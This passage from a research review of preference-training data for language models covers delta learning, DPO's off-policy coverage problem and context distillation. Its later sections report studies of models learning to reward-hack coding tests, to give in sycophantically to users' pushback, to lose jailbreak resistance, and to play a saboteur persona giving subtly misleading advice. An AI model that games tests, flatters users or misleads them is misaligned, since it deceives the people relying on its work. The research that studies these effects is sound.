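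| Training pairs | 11 benchmarks | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 | not reported |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 | 79.1 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 45.8 on these benchmarks, more than 11 points below the student, but pairing its answers with worse ones still improved the student.

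The fifth row comes closest to separating the author's effect from the labeller's, because only the labels changed. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and its labels produced no better model. The student trained on them scored slightly lower, which Geng and colleagues attribute to AlpacaEval 2's penalty on long answers. GPT-4o's labels had made the student write about 200 characters more per answer.

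Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The student improved more as the gap in quality widened, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. The student got worse in two pairings, where the 72B model's answers were chosen over the 32B's and the 14B's. In both cases DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. They suspect that this did harm because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own.

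### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. The student, the two teachers and the correct classifier are each a direction in space, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct one. Let α₀, α₊ and α₋ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it towards that teacher and away from the other. It starts to improve if

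(α₊ − α₋)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. On the right, s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's existing errors.

If a student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The left side is then 0.096, and training helps if s is below about 0.12. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, which keeps s close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

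This covers teachers whose errors point in random directions. Real models share training data and tendencies, so their errors may align with the student's more often. Training must also stop early enough, because the student gradually learns the teachers' errors along with the useful signal. The teachers only answer yes or no, so the student can't learn their style.

### What a fixed pair of authors teaches

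Delta learning has been used to train released models. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) says that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but that the same text became useful for DPO when paired with even worse answers. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version, the developers combined 125,000 pairs of this kind with 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1, and added 10,000 longer conversations.

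Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO had an unwanted side effect on that chat model. When they challenged its correct answers to factual questions with messages such as "That's wrong!", it switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time, up from 12% before DPO. Training on the delta learning pairs alone gave 35%, while the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase.

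The labelling rule explains why such a habit can spread. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the score that best fits the labels is

r(x, y) = ln( P(y | x, C) / P(y | x, R) )

An answer scores highly if C is much more likely to write it than R is. Any habit that sets C apart from R therefore raises the score, and quality raises it only to the extent that C's answers are better. For example, Qwen3 32B gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the trained model's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

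Reading the pairs would not have revealed this. Only 4% of the data is multi-turn conversations. The user corrects a fact in just 11 examples, and none of them shows the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, so the habit seems to come from slight differences spread over the whole dataset.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature predicts the label under this rule. If the feature appears in a share p₊ of the chosen author's answers and p₋ of the rejected author's, and the two answers are independent, then

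accuracy = ½ + ½ |p₊ − p₋|

For the invented phrase "it is worth checking", the formula gives the same 90% as before. It also applies within each subject, where the gap can be wider than overall. Suppose one author uses headings in 90% of maths answers and 10% of coding answers, and the other does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and coding questions, headings don't predict the label over the whole dataset, but they predict 90% of the labels within each subject. A language model can easily tell the subjects apart.

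When many models write the responses, the one that uses headings more often is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so these differences in style partly cancel. They won't cancel if better models generally share a habit, such as writing longer answers.

### Wanted difference against total difference

Huang and Goyal's DCRM, the ratio of wanted to total difference introduced with RLCD, is one way to compare these datasets. The figures below are for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with margins multiplied by 100 and DCRM rescaled for readability.

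| Training pairs | Token edits | Log-probability gap | Reward margin | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers from the model itself, rated | 427 | 32 | 2.82 | 4.54 |
| Both answers from Mistral, rated | 526 | 159 | 2.13 | 1.59 |
| Gemma against Mistral, rated | 542 | 226 | 2.03 | 1.13 |
| Gemma against Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 226 | 1.02 | 0.43 |

Labelling pairs by author leaves the distance between the answers unchanged but halves the margin, because every mislabelled pair subtracts from it. If all pairs had equally large margins, labels that matched the rater's on a share a of them would keep 2a − 1 of the original margin. At 70% agreement, roughly the rate for Gemma, that is 40%. The labels actually kept half, so the mislabelled pairs must have had smaller margins than average. At the 80.5% agreement that Geng and colleagues found, the same formula gives 61%.

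On this account, author-based labels should work best when the author is a reliable guide to quality and the two authors write alike. The agreement rates may partly explain why the rule hurt Huang and Goyal's models but not Geng and colleagues'. Similar writing is a less convincing explanation, because a shared model family apparently didn't make the answers more alike, at least by one measure of meaning. Geng and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair had almost the same average similarity in their Qwen pairs (0.115) as in Tülu 3's mixed pool (0.117).

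Huang and Goyal also examined what the models learned. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the answers in 200 pairs. When a reward model had labelled the pairs, about 40% of the differences were improvements in something that matters, such as correctness, compared with 36% when Gemma's answer was always chosen. They then compared LLaMA-2's answers before and after training in the same way. The shares were 29% with the reward model's labels and 19% with Gemma always chosen, so the gap between the two methods grew from about 4 percentage points in the data to 10 in the trained models.

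DCRM can also guide the choice of pairs. With five answers from each model, Huang and Goyal picked the pair with the highest ratio instead of the one with the widest reward margin. When all the answers came from Mistral, this raised LLaMA-2's win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.5% to 17.4% and LLaMA-3.2's from 19.4% to 21.7%. Similar answers also need to differ in quality. When Huang and Goyal left the reward margin out of the ratio and selected from LLaMA-2's own answers, its win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full ratio.

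The DCRM ratio can miss shortcuts because it is computed one pair at a time, while a shortcut is a property of the whole dataset. If every chosen answer began with the same emoji and no rejected answer did, the emoji would predict every label, yet it would add only one or two edits to each pair and barely lower DCRM. Curci and colleagues' formula would reveal this shortcut, but someone has to think of a feature before measuring it.

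### Results that still conflict

Curci and colleagues tested delta learning on six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the prompts from OLMo 2 1B's preference data. Training on the original answers, which came from many models and were labelled by an LLM judge, improved the average score of all six. When the team replaced these with answers from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, and always labelled the 4B model's answer as chosen and the 0.6B model's as rejected, three models got worse and the other three stayed level or improved much less.

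They then trained OLMo 2 1B on the original data and on answers from several fixed pairs of models. The original data raised its average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Geng and colleagues had run nearly the same experiment with OLMo 2 7B and a pair of Qwen 2.5 models. OLMo 2 7B gained about six points on the same kinds of test, which covered instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics. Melikidze and colleagues' largest gain for a chat model also came from a fixed pair, with Qwen 3 32B's answers preferred over those of Qwen 3 0.6B.

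The student's size may explain some of this. Several of Curci and colleagues' pairs preferred answers from a model with 27 or 32 billion parameters to answers from one with 7 or 9 billion, so even the rejected answers were probably far better than what a student with 1 billion could write. Geng and colleagues saw harm in the same situation. But this can't explain the poor results with the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pair, whose rejected answers came from a model smaller than any of the six students. Adding more author models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most students, which suggests that the narrow choice of authors was a cause.

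The safety results don't consistently follow the difference between the two teachers either. Geng and colleagues' best student became much easier to jailbreak, and they note that Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote its preferred responses, is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, which wrote the rejected ones. But Llama 3.2 3B is harder to jailbreak than the 1B model, and the student trained on that pair still lost eight points of resistance. Training on Tülu 3's own pairs, which GPT-4o labeled, lowered resistance by 11 points. Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the prompts, which all these datasets share and which may bring out few useful differences in safety.

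Wang and colleagues used safety prompts but did not label the same answers in two ways. Geng and colleagues relabelled one set of answers, but they report only general benchmarks. Relabelling the safety pairs with a reward model would show how much of the failure came from wrong labels, such as good refusals marked as rejected, and how much remained when the labels were right but it was still easy to tell which model wrote each answer.

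## Off-policy preference data: training on answers the model did not write

Most of the preference data described so far is off-policy. Even if every label is correct, it may contain few answers that the model being trained would give.

Whether the model wrote the answers it trains on matters most for DPO. Standard DPO only makes the model more or less likely to write the answers already in the dataset, while an RLHF policy keeps writing new answers throughout training.

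### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to raise the average reward while staying close to a reference model, π_ref. This is usually the model as it was before preference training. A constant, β, sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from it. If we knew the true rewards, the best policy would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

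r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the policy's implicit reward for an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

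The reference model is fixed, so the loss for each pair depends only on the ratio of π(y⁺ | x) to π(y⁻ | x), not on the probability of any other answer.

### Three answers and one comparison

Suppose a request has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset has a single pair, with A chosen over B. Nobody has rated C. The table compares two policies that DPO could produce with β set to 1.

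| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability, "mostly A" policy | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Probability, "mostly C" policy | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Implicit reward, "mostly A" policy | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.00 |
| Implicit reward, "mostly C" policy | −2.30 | −3.69 | 1.56 |

Both policies make A four times as likely as B, so A's implicit reward is 1.39 higher than B's and the loss is 0.22 for both. But the "mostly C" policy gives an unrated answer 95% of the time.

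RLHF would distinguish these policies because it penalizes Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, which covers everything the policy writes. The divergence is 0.15 for "mostly A" and 1.35 for "mostly C". The reward model would have to score C 3.86 points above A for "mostly C" to be the best policy. A reward model could make that mistake, but DPO's loss allows the same outcome without one.

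Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a more extreme example. In it, the reference model never writes the third answer, but a policy that writes it 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss. PPO can't produce that policy because the penalty for departing from the reference model would be infinite. The researchers prove that any policy PPO finds by maximising the learned reward also minimises the DPO loss, but the reverse is false. Real language models give every answer some probability, so in practice the penalty is large rather than infinite.

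### How probability reaches unrated answers

The loss permits the "mostly C" policy, but training doesn't necessarily produce it. If each answer had its own adjustable score, a training step would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was four times as likely as B, the probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, so C would be slightly less likely than at the start. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that an answer missing from the data keeps exactly the same probability. The example shows that this can only be approximate, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

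A language model uses the same parameters to produce every answer, and the chosen and rejected answers to a request often share wording. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-Properties* that lowering the probability of a rejected answer can therefore also lower the probability of the chosen one, and the lost probability has to go to other answers.

They also point out that the loss is steeper in the rejected answer's probability than in the chosen one's, by a factor of π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x), which would be four in the example. This difference is less significant than it looks, because the loss is always equally steep in the two answers' log-probabilities. The shared wording is the more convincing part of the explanation.

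Yan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that had four prompts and ten answers, two of which never appeared in a preference pair. The chosen answers became more likely at first and then less likely, while the two unrated answers gained probability. The effect was mild when the network initially gave each chosen and rejected answer a probability of 12%, to imitate on-policy data, rather than the 2% used to imitate off-policy data. They designed the network to amplify the problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real models.

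### Early evidence for fresh answers

Researchers describe this as a problem of coverage, or how well the data represents the answers a good policy would give. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied when poor coverage matters, using artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length.

In one task the shortest answers were best, but the reference model rarely wrote short ones. There, PPO learned faster from small, fresh batches of answers than from large batches that went out of date during training. In another task the best length was about average, so the model already tended to write good answers, and fresh batches made little difference. Fresh answers also worked better in experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model of human preferences.

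In the artificial tasks, the reward model that scored the fresh answers was trained on the same offline pairs that other methods used directly. Fresh sampling therefore helped by applying the existing human judgments to the policy's current answers, without adding new ones.

Tajwar and colleagues also compared methods that only imitate good answers with methods, such as DPO, that also lower the probability of bad ones. The second kind generally worked better, and sampling fresh answers from the model during training helped further. When the best answers were already likely under the reference model, offline imitation could be enough.

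Xu and colleagues found a large effect in safety training. Their Llama-2-7B model started with a safety rate of 41.6%, and DPO on existing pairs raised this only to 55.4%. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised it to 71.8%. They then had the fine-tuned model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model, applied DPO and repeated the process. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four, about the same as PPO's, but the model remained much less helpful than the PPO model.

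On difficult programming problems, DPO did worse than the starting model even when it was repeated with fresh answers. With ten submissions allowed per problem, the starting model solved 15.2% of the problems, DPO 0%, repeated DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. Test cases checked the programs, so bad labels are unlikely to explain DPO's poor results.

### Quality, contrast and a share of on-policy answers

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the policy that DPO would reach if it fitted the data perfectly. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen answers and π_l that of rejected answers. If the two are sampled independently, then

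π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

This is another form of the log-ratio reward from the stronger-against-weaker pairs, and a small β magnifies it. With β = 0.1, an answer twice as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, over an answer equally common in both. If an answer appears in neither set, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula can't determine its probability.

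*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests which part of the ratio matters most, starting from the same intermediate Tülu 3 model as the delta learning experiments. A reward model ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
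| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the result by about 3 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by almost 11. In a separate comparison, better chosen answers added 7 to 9 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed about the same. With identical chosen answers, widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

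A rejected answer can be too bad to be useful or too close to the chosen one, but the choice hardly matters across a wide range in between. *Finding the Sweet Spot* has Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 200 answers to each prompt and always uses the one with the highest reward as the chosen answer. The win rate was between 47.7% and 48.1% when the rejected answer's reward was average, or one or two standard deviations below average. It fell to 43.1% when the rejected answer was the worst one, and to 25.9% when its reward was two standard deviations above average.

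Open post-training recipes, such as Olmo 3's, often use answers from other models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests the effect of making some of the data on-policy, again starting from the Tülu 3 model. With good chosen answers, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% (20% gave 39.2%). With poor chosen answers, the same change raised the score only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

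The gain didn't extend to every benchmark: with good chosen answers and 10% on-policy data, the score on grade-school maths problems rose by 1.4 points, but the score on TruthfulQA fell by 1.9. The team used the model's own answers only as rejected answers, so the experiment doesn't show what fully on-policy pairs would do. They stopped at 20% because earlier work, including the Tülu 3 report, had linked too much on-policy data to unstable training.

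Another experiment paired a fixed set of good answers with rejected answers that the model wrote during training. This reached 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from imitating the good answers alone, as the team had predicted for small values of β. Rejected answers written by the model during training therefore add little when the good answers still come from elsewhere.

### Which answers suit which model

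A model's own answers are useful for training only if some of them are good. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models for two rounds of DPO and tried every order of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback, and a small preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

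| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
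| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3, which had already had extensive post-training, did better when trained on its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only been trained to imitate example answers, did best when it started with other models' answers and then switched to its own. The weaker models always did better with other models' answers, though many of the differences were under two points.

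Sun and colleagues suggest that training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied answers to learn what the rater prefers and later needs high-quality ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama-3 answers added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 answers added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data.

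Training on Zephyr's own answers did better still in that second round, adding 12.5 points after adjusting for length. But without that adjustment, the win rate was almost the same whether Zephyr trained on Llama-3's answers (37.0%) or its own (36.9%). Much of the apparent advantage of on-policy data may therefore come from shorter answers.

The team also offers a simple test for choosing between the two kinds of data. For each prompt, a preference model compares two answers from the model being trained with two off-policy ones. If the trained model's own answers win more often, the developer should train on those. These on-policy answers won 62% of comparisons for the original Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The printed formula for this score counts off-policy wins, but the rest of the paper makes sense only if it counts on-policy wins.

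The test identified the more effective data in 14 of the 15 comparisons in the table. This is good evidence that DPO does best with whichever source gives the better answers, a simpler explanation than two stages. UltraFeedback includes answers from GPT-4, which a weak model is unlikely to match. As the model improves, its own answers catch up, and being on-policy starts to give them an advantage.

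### Why repeated sampling improves coverage

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains this process mathematically for a simplified model. The first batch of comparisons moves the policy somewhat closer to the best one. Answers sampled from the improved policy then cover the best answers better, so each new comparison is more informative.

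Let C be the coverage penalty, which is larger when the starting model's answers represent the best policy poorly. Let R limit how far the best policy can be from the start, and let ε be the acceptable error. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of comparisons is

- Offline: C / ε²
- On-policy: the larger of R² / ε² and C · log(R / ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs about 100,000 comparisons and on-policy training about 3,900. The full coverage penalty multiplies the number of extra comparisons offline training needs for greater precision, but it applies only once per round in on-policy training.

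In practice the gain was smaller. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to label the answers. Three passes over fixed pairs raised its AlpacaEval score from 32.0% to 41.3%. With new answers for each round, it scored 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. On TruthfulQA, however, the model trained on fixed pairs scored higher, at 57.2% against 55.5%.

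### The implicit reward on unfamiliar answers

After DPO, a developer can use the implicit reward to score new answers without training a separate reward model. This works well on familiar data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward on the same preferences, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and over 90% of the time on other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

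These modest differences had a larger effect on training. Lin and colleagues first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with ordinary DPO, which raised its AlpacaEval score from 5.9% to 10.1%. In two further rounds, they had the model write new answers and labeled them with either the separate reward model or the implicit reward. The score rose to 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

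*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to the implicit reward's reliance on specific words. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, so answers with similar meanings tend to get similar scores. The implicit reward instead adds up the changes in probability of each token, or piece of text, in the answer. Making one way of agreeing more likely can make another less likely, because they compete for probability at the same position.

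Razin and colleagues tested this with four handwritten answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, marking agreement as chosen. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. When they paraphrased the answers, the separate reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so training had produced nearly the opposite preference for the new wordings.

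Eight answers leave little to learn except wording, so this is an extreme case. But the separate reward models also did better on paraphrases and translations after training on the much larger UltraFeedback. On maths and code, the implicit reward did as well or better, so it isn't worse under every kind of change. Its sensitivity to wording is a concern for datasets with stock phrases, such as the invented "it is worth checking", because an implicit reward may rely on such a phrase more than a separate reward model would.

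Razin and colleagues tested an implicit reward on a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. The implicit reward recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, although its model couldn't write any. This result counts against a common alternative explanation, that the implicit reward performs worse because its model must also learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them.

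### Reweighting and its limits

The remedy that takes the least extra work is to keep the existing pairs but change how much each one counts. *WPO* (2024), short for weighted preference optimisation, gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to generate. This imitates on-policy training without new answers or labels, and it adds little computation because DPO already computes the probability of both answers.

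*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO's weights aren't a true correction, which would divide an answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Omitting the division, as WPO does, is valid only if the original policy assigned every answer the same probability. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in the paper's experiments. The full correction is hard to apply to a dataset like UltraFeedback, which contains answers from many models, because a developer would need each answer's probability under the model that wrote it.

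Reweighting also can't supply missing answers. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO keeps DPO's relative objective, so the three-answer problem remains. The "mostly A" policy has about a 10% chance of writing A and then B in two tries (0.64 × 0.16), while the "mostly C" policy has a 0.04% chance. If the pair's weight follows these probabilities, it falls close to zero once the model has shifted to C, and the data can do little to reverse the shift.

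### The cost of fresh answers

Fresh sampling does address the three-answer problem. A policy that usually writes C will soon produce C for the rater to judge, and if C is bad, the next round of training can make the policy less likely to write it.

The drawback is that the model has to write answers in every round and a rater has to score them. People are usually too slow and expensive for this, so developers use a reward model or an LLM judge. The work also grows with the number of answers sampled. Writing 200 answers to each UltraFeedback instruction would produce nearly 13 million answers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports that, with 200 answers per instruction, using the worst of only five as the rejected answer works better than using the worst of all 200.

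More rounds of training don't always help. Kim and colleagues found that REBEL, a related method that learns from differences in reward, peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. They had predicted a decline because REBEL measures drift from the previous round's policy, not the original, so small changes accumulate. Using another alternative to DPO, Sun and colleagues saw Llama-3's score fall from 28.9% to 12.7% when they switched from off-policy to on-policy answers.

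### On-policy answers and a wrong rating criterion

Sampling fresh answers improves coverage, but it can't correct a bad rating criterion. Suppose answer C is confident and false, and the rater prefers confident answers. Sampling C more often would give the rater more chances to reward it, and training would make the model even more likely to write it. In their theory, Kim and colleagues assume that the labels follow the true preferences. If they don't, the learned preferences converge to the rater's, and faster convergence makes the model learn the rater's mistakes sooner.

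On-policy pairs stop the label from depending on which model wrote the answer, which may be partly why they produced the safest models in *More is Less*. But the rater may still favour longer or more confident answers.

In Sun and colleagues' results, two on-policy rounds raised Llama-3's unadjusted win rate from 24.5% to 50.6%, but its answers also grew from an average of 1,924 characters to 2,473. The length-adjusted win rate was 44.5%, so most of the improvement remained. The extra length could reflect more useful content or PairRM's bias toward long answers. More on-policy samples labelled by PairRM can't show which explanation is right, but a second rater that compared answers of equal length could.

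## Filtered answers from a bad prompt: training with the sampling prompt removed or changed

A model's own answers can still be off-policy if it generated them under a different prompt from the one used in training. For example, a developer might add an instruction to the prompt when sampling answers, discard the answers that fail some check, and then train the model on the rest with the instruction removed.

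Sometimes the developer wants the instruction's effects to carry over, for example to give a model a personality. Carry-over becomes a problem when the instruction encouraged bad behaviour and the check was supposed to remove it.

### Context distillation and character training

Context distillation means sampling answers with an extra prompt, c, and then training the model to give them without it. The loss for each answer is

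loss = −log π(y | x), with y sampled from P(y | x, c)

The average loss is lowest when π(y | x) equals P(y | x, c). The trained model then responds to the request x alone the way the sampled model responded to x and c together.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave three small models 11 personalities, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a saboteur. The researchers described each character in about ten first-person statements, put these in the system prompt of a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, and had it answer ordinary requests in character. They also made the teacher's reasoning start with a sentence about expressing its character traits. They then deleted the system prompt and the reasoning, so a training example for the sarcastic assistant contained only a user's message and a sarcastic reply.

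DPO used these replies as the chosen answers. The rejected answers came from the model being trained, which answered the same messages without a character prompt. As in RLCD, each answer was labeled as chosen or rejected depending on its prompt, although here the two answers also came from different models.

In a second stage, each trained model was given the character prompt and wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as biographies and diary entries, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. For training, the team removed the prompt from the reflections. In the conversations, they kept a version that explained the situation but didn't list the character's traits.

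To test whether the persona had become the default, Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing and had a classifier predict the persona from the reply. The trained models were more likely to stay in character than models that only had the persona in their system prompt, which often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued from there. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's score (maximum 1) was 0.79 after the first training stage and 0.95 after both.

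The prompt can also change the content of the answers. The saboteur's description included giving helpful-sounding but misleading advice. Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 67.4% to 53.9% after training on this character, but only to 65.3% after training on the loving one. Maiya and colleagues point out that many of the saboteur's training examples were subtly wrong answers.

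### What a filter changes

A developer could try to keep the useful effects of a prompt by discarding the bad answers. With a perfect filter, the model learns to imitate this distribution:

P(y | x, c, y passes) = P(y | x, c) / P(pass | x, c), for every answer y that passes

The filter divides the probability of every remaining answer by the same number, so the ratio between any two of them is the same as it was under c.

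In an invented example, a model writes one of two correct programs, and only the first comes with reasoning that discusses the tests. The model writes the first program a tenth of the time under a plain prompt and half the time under a prompt that insists on passing the tests. Both programs are honest, so both pass the filter, and training on samples from the second prompt with that prompt removed teaches the model to discuss the tests half the time even without it.

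### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested whether such leftovers matter by studying reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. Each coding problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to include a special case for the wrong test, which the team counted as cheating.

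GPT-4o-mini wrote its reasoning and a program for each problem. The system prompt told it to make every test pass, adding special cases for faulty tests if necessary, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. An LLM judge found that it cheated 28% of the time.

The team sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept one honest solution at random, dropping any problem that had none. They also read through much of the data and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 solutions.

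They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to imitate these solutions, once with the original system prompt and once without it. On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the prompt cheated less than before. The model trained without the prompt cheated significantly more, although every program it had imitated was honest.

The cause is probably in the reasoning, which the filter didn't check. Half of the reasoning traces mention a test case, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. In one, the model considers adding conditions to get around the incorrect tests, then writes a correct program anyway. But of ten traces sampled at random, the team rated only two as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent.

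A reader of the post suggested that training changes a model's reasoning more easily than its final answers, and that the model then makes its answers fit the reasoning. If a share s of the traces aim at passing the tests, the cheating rate is

s · (cheating rate after such a trace) + (1 − s) · (cheating rate after any other trace)

The invented figures below show how honest examples could raise this total. Imitating honest programs cuts both cheating rates by a quarter. Removing the prompt also raises s to 32%, the share in the real training data.

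| Invented figures (%) | Model that rarely cheats | Model that often cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that aim at passing the tests, before training | 10 | 30 |
| Cheating after such a trace, before training | 40 | 80 |
| Cheating after any other trace, before training | 2 | 10 |
| Overall cheating before training | 5.8 | 31.0 |
| Overall cheating, trained with the prompt kept | 4.4 | 23.3 |
| Overall cheating, trained with the prompt removed | 10.6 | 24.3 |

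The real results followed this pattern. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions with the prompt removed, GPT-4o cheated more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more with the prompt removed than with it kept. So the honest solutions did help, and removing the prompt cancelled some or all of the benefit.

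### Doubts about the experiment

The result comes from 146 examples and a single kind of coding problem, so it may not hold elsewhere. But the team first saw it in a multiple-choice version of the same task, where the model picked between an honest program and a cheating one. That version didn't need a judge to identify cheating, so mistakes by the judge are an unlikely explanation.

The most useful missing control is training on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Several readers asked for it, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed it would be valuable. If cheating still rose, the programs would have to contain some trace of the prompt. One reader expected most of the increase in cheating to disappear under this control.

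A milder control would select reasoning that doesn't mention the tests. Azarbal and colleagues predicted that halving the mentions would shrink the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for the other models. They expected a smaller reduction for GPT-4o-mini because it had written the training data and so might also be picking up something less visible than talk about tests.

They say that removing a prompt in this way is "almost certainly not" why frontier models cheat today. Their broader concern is that other kinds of training might also make a model think more about cheating, and that a reward that only checks the final answer would not discourage this.

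### Subliminal learning as a rival explanation

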